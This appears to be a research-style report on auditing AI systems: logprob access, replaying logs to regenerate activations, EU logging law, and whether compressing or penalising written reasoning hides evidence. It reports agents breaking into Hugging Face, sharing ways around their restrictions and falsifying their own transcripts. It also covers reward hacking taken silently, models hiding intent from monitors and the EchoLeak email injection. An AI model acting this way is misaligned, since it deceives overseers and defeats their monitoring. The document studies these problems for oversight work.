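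In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells customers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol. An auditor can therefore get logprobs from the first three only with reasoning off, and the models may behave differently in that mode than in the one a customer used. OpenAI's November changelog entry for GPT-6.2 does not mention logprobs.

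Google also seems to have restricted access to logprobs. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced that Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, would return logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the service had begun to reject such requests for the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, reported getting no logprobs from either model, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These are customers' reports and do not cover Gemini 4.

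Access can also change without warning. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer said that requests to GPT-5.2 that had worked until a few days earlier were now failing. An audit that depends on logprobs from someone else's API could lose access to them partway through.

Skapars and colleagues recommend restricting access to logits because an attacker can use the same methods to recover private prompts. A provider could still give logits to an approved auditor under a separate arrangement.

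Operators who run an open-weight model themselves don't face these limits. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that vLLM, a popular program for running such models, can return any number of logits. To keep the logits as evidence, an operator has to save them when the model answers.

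## What can saved logs restore, and what do they miss?

An operator can regenerate hidden states and logits for a later audit by replay, which means running the saved text through the saved model again. The operator does not have to save them because they depend only on the text the model received, its weights and the way the computer did the arithmetic.

### Recomputing activations instead of storing them

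In symbols, the activations T are a function of three things:

T = f(x, θ, r)

Here x is the list of tokens, θ is the weights, and r covers numerical details such as the precision of each number and the order in which the processor adds numbers. Together, these determine T completely, so a record of all three holds at least as much information about any audit question as T does.

It also takes up far less space. In a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, at two bytes a number, the layer outputs for each token come to

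32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes = 256 KiB

A token needs only about 17 bits, so its layer outputs take up about 123,000 times as much space. A 1,000-token conversation takes up about 262 MB as layer outputs and 2 KB as tokens. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at the same precision, but the operator saves them only once. After about 61,000 tokens, the layer outputs would fill more space than the weights.

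Replay works for the model's own answer as well as for the prompt. The auditor feeds in the prompt and the saved answer together, and the model can compute all the hidden states in one pass because each state depends only on the tokens up to its position. The model doesn't generate the answer again, so random sampling can't change it. The record should hold the token IDs as well as the text, since the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens.

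### What has to be in the record

The tokens in x are everything the model received, and a user typically sees only some of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt. A user who had saved one of those conversations would have the question and the answer, but not the instruction that explains the answer. Replaying the conversation without that instruction would produce different hidden states.

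Documents that the system looks up cause a similar problem. Suppose an assistant reads an entry in a document store on Monday and someone corrects the entry on Tuesday. An auditor who repeats the lookup on Wednesday gives the model a different text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a copy of such a store shows only its state at one moment, but they don't measure how often such changes spoil a replay.

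Agents, which are models that take many steps with tools such as browsers, also often accumulate more text than the model can read at once. The software around the model then drops the oldest text or replaces it with a summary. Suppose a lending agent reads a 40-page application, condenses it to one page and bases its decision on that page. If the operator saved only the summary, and it omits the applicant's postcode, an auditor can learn no more about the postcode from it than its other contents imply. If the operator saved all 41 pages without marking where the summary replaced the application, an auditor may replay the decision with the full application included and get hidden states the model never had. To avoid both problems, the operator has to save the exact text the model received at each step.

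An agent's context can differ from its history. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of the agents' containers, the closed environments they worked in, had been reset to an earlier state. The reset erased recent activity from both the agent's context and its transcript. One agent later came across its own messages and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Replaying the surviving transcript would match that agent's context after the reset, but it could not restore the hidden states from the erased period.

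An auditor also needs the right weights, and a model's name may not identify them. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI withdrew within days. An auditor who queried "GPT-4o" in May about an answer from late April would have been testing a different model. This update became public, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may also change or retire a model without announcing it. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. They list this as a missing capability, and the EU's AI Act does not define a mechanism for it.

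Even when a developer still has the weights, an auditor may be unable to use them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later replay possible but gives outsiders no right to do it. In the Hugging Face case, a research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers, so METR could not query it. Replay is easier to guarantee with an open-weight model because anyone can keep a copy, as long as the operator recorded which version it ran.

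Sampling settings matter when the log is missing the model's answer or when an auditor wants the model to write it again. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices. Without the seed, an auditor can still run the prompt many times and estimate how often the model gives the harmful answer. That estimate is often more useful than one exact repetition for judging how dangerous a system is.

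### The same input can give different numbers

The details in r are the hardest to record. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They always took the most likely token, which removes deliberate randomness. They still got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

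He and colleagues traced the variation to the way servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of a batch affects how the processor divides up its sums, so the numbers behind one person's answer depend partly on how busy the service is. They rewrote those operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The change made generation slower. In a test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26.

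Hardware has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at 16-bit precision with different types and numbers of processors and different batch sizes. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, again with no deliberate randomness. Doing the calculations in 32 bits, while still storing the weights in 16, made the results much more stable.

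In these experiments, the models generated new answers, so a single changed token could change the rest of the answer. When an auditor replays a saved answer, the tokens are fixed, and each hidden state should differ from the original only by rounding errors. Those errors are unlikely to stop a probe from reading a fact that the hidden state encodes strongly.

Rounding differences could matter for a close decision. Suppose a lending model gave "approve" a logit of 10.00 and "refuse" a logit of 10.02. If rounding shifts one of them by 0.03, the replay may produce an approval even though the bank refused the loan. The auditor would still learn that the decision was almost a tie, which may be the most important fact about it. To reproduce the original numbers exactly, the auditor would also need the software version, the type and number of processors, and either the batch size or a system whose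 results don't depend on it.

### Which evidence vanishes first

Traditional digital forensics has an "order of volatility", a rule that investigators should collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems:

| Order | Evidence | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activations and other data in the AI processor's memory | Instruments installed before the incident |
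| 2 | The full text given to the model | Logging by the system that runs the model |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool requests in transit | A capture running at the time |
| 4 | The host computer's memory | Ordinary memory forensics, which supports AI software poorly |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Whether logging was on |
| 6 | The document store | A snapshot from the right moment |
| 7 | The agent's saved actions and memory | Whether the agent's software records them |
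| 8 | Weights | Access from whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the model | Access from the original developer |

They point out that the people an incident affects first can seldom reach the most durable evidence, because the developer keeps it. Replay can regenerate most of the activations (first row) from the logged text and the weights (second and eighth rows), so an investigator does not have to capture the activations before they disappear. But this works only if someone logged the full text, and the weights may belong to a different company.

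Dehghantanha and Homayoun use their imagined case of the financial assistant to show what each kind of access allows. The model's provider, with white-box access that includes the fine-tuning data, links the bad advice to poisoned training examples, a finding they rate as high confidence. The advice firm, with grey-box access, can show that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured, which they rate as medium confidence. The regulator, with black-box access, can save only transcripts and the version names it receives. It can show a pattern of harmful advice but cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or its inputs, so they rate its conclusion as low confidence.

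The case is invented, so these grades illustrate the framework without testing it. A real provider with full access could also fail to find the cause, because methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are approximate in large models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold, not a validated standard.

Ezell and colleagues make a more detailed proposal for agents. They want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and the code that passes messages between the model and its tools. This would help when, for example, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the surrounding software didn't pass along all the error messages. They also want a change log for each version of the model and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

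Even a complete activity log leaves out some facts. If an agent works through a browser, its log may consist of screenshots. Ezell and colleagues note that these may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data collection policy in an earlier session.

Ezell and colleagues apply their proposal to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. They argue that the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning would help to decide between these explanations, but nobody has tested this. Their proposal and Dehghantanha and Homayoun's are both frameworks, and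 neither paper reports an experiment in which investigators with better records found causes more often.

Keeping every log takes up storage and puts privacy at risk, because prompts contain people's medical questions, business plans and passwords. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If someone discovers harm after the logs have expired, investigators will not be able to recover the conversation from the model's weights alone. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and store logs longer for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

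### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include those used to judge whether people are creditworthy, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (Article 12, reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, 2024). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and to monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it.

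The Act specifies minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. DATUREX (2024), a German data protection firm, reprints the list from Article 12(3), which covers the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who checked the result.

Under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep these logs, if they are under their control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

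The logging duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Articles 12 and 19 are in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, those sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

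Article 73 is in Chapter IX of the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 73* page shows, so the delay to Chapter III does not directly postpone it. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed sections, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

Even when they apply, these articles will not guarantee that an auditor can replay a decision. Suppose a bank's log records that the system scored application 4,012 at 14:03, recommended refusal and passed the case to a named employee. This entry could help the bank monitor the system, but it contains neither the text of the application nor the version of the model. Article 12 does not mention prompts, weights, seeds or activations. It does require traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a regulator or a technical standard could require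 more detailed logs on that basis.

A company that builds its system on another company's model may be unable to record some of these things. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with a bank's compliance and development teams in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The company that sells the finished recruitment system must meet the Act's requirements, but it may depend on the model's developer for the technical information it needs to prove compliance. The seller can log every prompt it sends and every answer it receives, but it can't log changes to the model that the developer doesn't disclose.

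### The records from the OpenAI incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how much investigators can establish from an unusually large set of logs. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. Their two main sources were a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The message board's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

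From these, METR established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also worked out the order of the main events and which agents had coordinated the others. The agents' reasoning gave evidence about their motives that their actions alone could not. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score their test, or in information about it. But an AI system did this classification, and METR did not have time to check it in detail.

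OpenAI first gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then searched for every agent that had accessed the board and supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely agent for six more.

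METR could make this check only because it had two records of the same events. With the transcripts alone, it would have had no direct way to see that most of the activity was missing. The larger set also changed the findings, since METR hadn't known until then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

METR estimates that the final set still lacked a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the board. Container resets had erased about 3–4% of what the agents did after they found the board, and some transcripts stopped early. The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened. METR estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and assumed a steady pace in between. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so METR could check the method.

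Repairing a system after an incident can accidentally destroy records, which is a reason to copy the logs first. For example, agents were using an earlier message board in June. In early July, OpenAI found a security problem in the software that hosted it and switched to a fresh copy, which OpenAI says erased all the messages. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, were falsified, meaning that the record of some command did not match what the computer had done. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the result. METR found only small, obvious cases, but it could not rule out subtler ones, because successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

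A replay can still work when the transcript contains a false entry of this kind. METR reports that the technique did not let agents see any output missing from the transcript. The model had received the word "SPOOFTEST", so feeding it that word again would regenerate the right hidden states. But the transcript is wrong about what happened on the computer. To check that, an investigator needs a second record that the agent cannot alter, such as a log from the network or the system under attack.

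METR could not replay most of the agents because it had no access to the research model. Both of its main sources were text. At the 256 KiB per token calculated above, the layer outputs for a 2-million-token transcript would take up about 520 GB, and many transcripts were longer. If OpenAI still has the weights and the full inputs, someone with access to them could regenerate the layer outputs for the parts of the record that survive.

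The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and transcripts alone could hardly have settled that question. METR had earlier proposed that investigators look into such causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full inquiry of this kind to take weeks or months.

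The volume of text was also a limit. METR spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on having GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, and the model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One of these AI readers overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called its analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR saw no specific case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

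Investigators outside a company have much less information. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts left on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were working on a different task. The researchers rebuilt many deleted pages from the sites' edit histories, but some sites did not save short edits, so a few pages could not be recovered. The posts show agents sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Without the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's internal records, the researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

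## Does compressing a model's written reasoning remove what auditors read?

In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the agents' written reasoning gave evidence about their motives that their actions could not. Developers have a reason to train models to write less reasoning, since every token takes time and money. In principle, such training can remove remarks that an auditor would want. Penalising models for the content of their reasoning is riskier, because the evidence of misconduct can disappear while the misconduct continues.

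A reasoning trace is cheap to save and needs no probe to read, but it need not record everything that shaped the answer. When a model writes its answer, attention draws on the original prompt as well as the trace, so a fact in a loan application can affect the decision without appearing in the trace. If R is the trace and Z is a fact about the prompt X, the data processing inequality gives

I(Z;R) ≤ I(Z;X)

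This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a trace with zero bits of information about an applicant's postcode could still precede a decision that depends on the postcode.

### A bottleneck for reasoning

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, treat the shortening of traces as a problem of lossy compression. The original bottleneck objective suits a representation that stands between the input and the prediction. A trace doesn't, because the model can still see the prompt. They therefore ask the trace only for what it adds to the prompt, in an objective called the conditional information bottleneck:

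maximise I(Y;R|X) − βI(X;R)

The first term is the information the trace adds about the correct answer, Y, for a reader who already has the prompt. The second term penalises information the trace carries about the prompt, and a larger β means heavier compression.

Taken literally, the first term is zero for a maths problem with one correct answer, because the problem already determines the answer and no trace can add mutual information about it. A good trace instead adds usable information, because the model often can't get from the problem to the answer in one step.

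In training, Massoli and colleagues replace both terms with quantities that a computer can calculate:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) + β Σ log q(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that a second language model assigns to each token of the trace. That model stays fixed during training and receives the earlier tokens of the trace but not the prompt. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each token lowers the reward, and improbable tokens lower it most. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. The average total penalty per trace, minus the entropy of the trace given the prompt, is an upper bound on I(X;R).

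For each problem, the model writes 16 traces with answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a correct trace has 4,000 tokens, with an average penalty of 1 per token before multiplying by β. At β = 0.00005, the lighter of the two main settings, the total penalty is 0.2 and the reward is 0.8. A correct trace half as long, with the same average penalty per token, would get a reward of 0.9.

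An ordinary length penalty is a special case of this reward. If q gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, each token adds the same penalty, so the total depends only on the number of tokens.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems and the average length of a trace in tokens.

| Model | Before | Light compression | Strongest compression |
|---|---|---|---|
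| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 44.8%, 6,747 | 46.3%, 5,101 | 44.7%, 3,370 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 43.8%, 16,961 | 46.1%, 15,737 | 44.7%, 13,602 |
| DLER-1.5B | 43.7%, 2,799 | 45.0%, 2,621 | 42.2%, 1,705 |
| DLER-7B | 54.4%, 2,468 | 54.5%, 2,076 | 52.9%, 1,640 |

Light compression shortened the traces by 6% to 24% and slightly raised average accuracy. The strongest setting halved DeepScaleR's traces with almost no loss of accuracy. It shortened the two DLER models' traces by more than a third and lowered their accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. An existing method that trains DeepScaleR to hit a target length produced even shorter traces, of 2,334 tokens, but accuracy fell to 39.7%.

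The accuracy gains are less certain than the reductions in length. Two of the five problem sets have only 30 problems each, and about three quarters of Nemotron's net improvement came from one of the other three. All the models are also small by current standards.

### Remarks that do not help the answer

The reward formula implies that training will discourage a remark that doesn't help the model reach the right answer, even if an auditor would want it. Adding a remark to a trace changes the expected reward by

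(change in the chance of a correct answer) − β × (cost of the remark's tokens)

apart from any effect on the cost of later tokens. If the first part is zero, the remark can only lower the reward.

Suppose a lending model's trace includes the sentence "The file contains a note telling me to approve this applicant", and the model would have approved the loan anyway. If the sentence has 12 tokens with a penalty of 4 each, it lowers the reward by 0.0024 at the lighter setting. The reward for a correct answer is much larger, at 1, but when all 16 traces reach the correct answer, their rewards differ only by the penalty. The standard version of the training algorithm also rescales rewards within each group, so small differences still affect training.

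The penalty should be largest for specific remarks. The model that sets it has not seen the loan application, so it will assign a much lower probability to a name or an account number than to a stock phrase. If compression removes these details from the written reasoning, an auditor who has the application can still read them there, but loses the sign that the reasoning model took them into account.

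This is a deduction from the formula. Massoli and colleagues did not test whether compressed traces are less useful to auditors, but they did count expressions such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" and "I made a mistake". Their models used fewer of these per 1,000 tokens than models trained under a flat length penalty: 7.5 instead of 12.2 for DeepScaleR, and 5.3 instead of 10.6 for DLER-1.5B.

Massoli and colleagues regard these phrases as markers of redundant reasoning. Their accuracy results support this view, since their models beat flat-penalty models with traces of about the same length by 3.9 and 1.6 percentage points. An auditor might still want the phrases as signs of where the model was unsure.

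In one of their examples, the task is to find the two-digit number whose cube is 912,673. The original model used 965 tokens to try 98, find it too large, try 97 and check the result. The compressed model used 210 tokens and stated that the cube root is approximately 97, since 97³ = 912,673. Both answers are right, and an auditor can verify either one, but the shorter trace shows no search, so it leaves open how the model arrived at 97.

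### When does a length penalty make reasoning unreadable?

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a length penalty directly in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). They separate the reward for a model's final output from any reward for the text of its reasoning trace. The two conflict when no text that scores well can also describe the computation the task requires, and they predict that the trace will then become misleading or unreadable.

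In one task from Kaufmann and colleagues, a model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state. It needed to write out the intermediate steps, so a length penalty conflicted with the task. The model used abbreviations, and a reader could no longer tell for certain what the trace was about. Traces stayed readable when the reward for how the model wrote did not conflict with the reward for the task. For example, a demand to write only in capital letters would not conflict, because a model can describe any plan in capitals. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that models were much harder to train when the rewards conflicted, which they attribute to a strong tendency in current models towards transparent reasoning.

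These results suggest that a moderate length penalty can be safe if the trace has more steps than it needs. They give less assurance that optional remarks, such as the lending model's sentence about the note, will stay in the trace, because the framework concerns whether a short trace could still describe the necessary computation.

The conditional bottleneck may be less likely than a flat penalty to produce private shorthand. Replacing a phrase with one odd symbol always lowers a flat penalty, because it saves tokens. The bottleneck reward could penalize the symbol more than the ordinary words, because the fixed model would assign it a low probability. The compressed traces that Massoli and colleagues print are in plain English, which fits this argument, but they did not try the coin-flip task.

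### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

In October 2026, Google reported a more direct loss of evidence in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A training run penalised a model for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended), and the penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

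A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. If the two figures cover the same number of tasks, they imply that the model did some of both. Out of every 100 shortcuts it took before the change, the model mentioned about 89 and took 11 silently. Afterwards, it would have mentioned about 35 and taken 20 silently, nearly double the earlier number of silent shortcuts. Shortcuts would then have fallen by about 46% in total, but an auditor who counted them by reading traces would report a fall of 61%.

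These figures show that information was lost from the written reasoning, but not that the model itself lost it, since the model still had to find each shortcut in order to take it. The penalty changed what the model wrote before taking the shortcut. The model's activations may still have held signs of the plan, and rerunning the model on the saved tokens could regenerate those activations, but the counts don't show whether a probe could read the signs.

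OpenAI had seen a similar effect earlier. According to its paper *CoT Monitoring*, including a trace monitor's score in the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents at first. With too much of this training, the agents hid their intent and still cheated at a significant rate. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some of the gains from training so that traces still show what agents intend.

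Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the model's safety documents, quotes Google's wider policy: "we avoid training directly against our monitors". thezvi also reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, with somewhat worse performance on hard tasks.

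### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Traces leave things out even when nobody has penalised their content. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models test questions with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor says the answer is A". When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For more troubling hints, such as one that claimed unauthorised access to the system, the rates fell to 20% and 29%.

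The traces that left out the hint were also longer. Claude's averaged 2,064 tokens, compared with 1,439 for those that mentioned it. This counts against using length as a measure of how much a trace reveals. Question difficulty may explain part of the gap, because the models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which probably take more tokens to answer.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this but mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases, often writing a false justification instead.

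Models can learn to report such influences. *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel and Turpin) describes how researchers at the company Scale trained models to acknowledge the cues that swayed them. The models still learned to exploit cues in later training, but almost always said so. This suggests that the earlier omissions were failures of reporting. But a model might learn to mention any cue it sees, even if it didn't affect the answer, so an auditor would still have to remove the cue and see whether the answer changes.

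A trace may be informative even if it doesn't mention a hint the model was given. A July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the test of naming the hint counted as faithful by other measures. An auditor might therefore detect the hint's influence by comparing traces written with and without it, but could easily miss that influence in a single trace.

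### More text can make a monitor worse

Many companies use one model to monitor another, and giving the monitor more text does not always help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6.2 Astra review records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra committed violations. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of them when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning.

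The extra text cannot have reduced the information available, so the problem must be in how the monitor used it. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In other tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reading the trace helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

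Short traces have a different weakness, which is that a model may be able to steer them more easily. In tests of more than 13 models up to GPT-5.4, models were worse at following instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning as the traces grew longer, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The low overall rates in those tests are out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

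AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote far less reasoning after being told that someone was monitoring it. Financial Express adds that some of the model's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only requests to tools. An auditor of those runs would have to rely on the model's actions and whatever they could learn from its activations.
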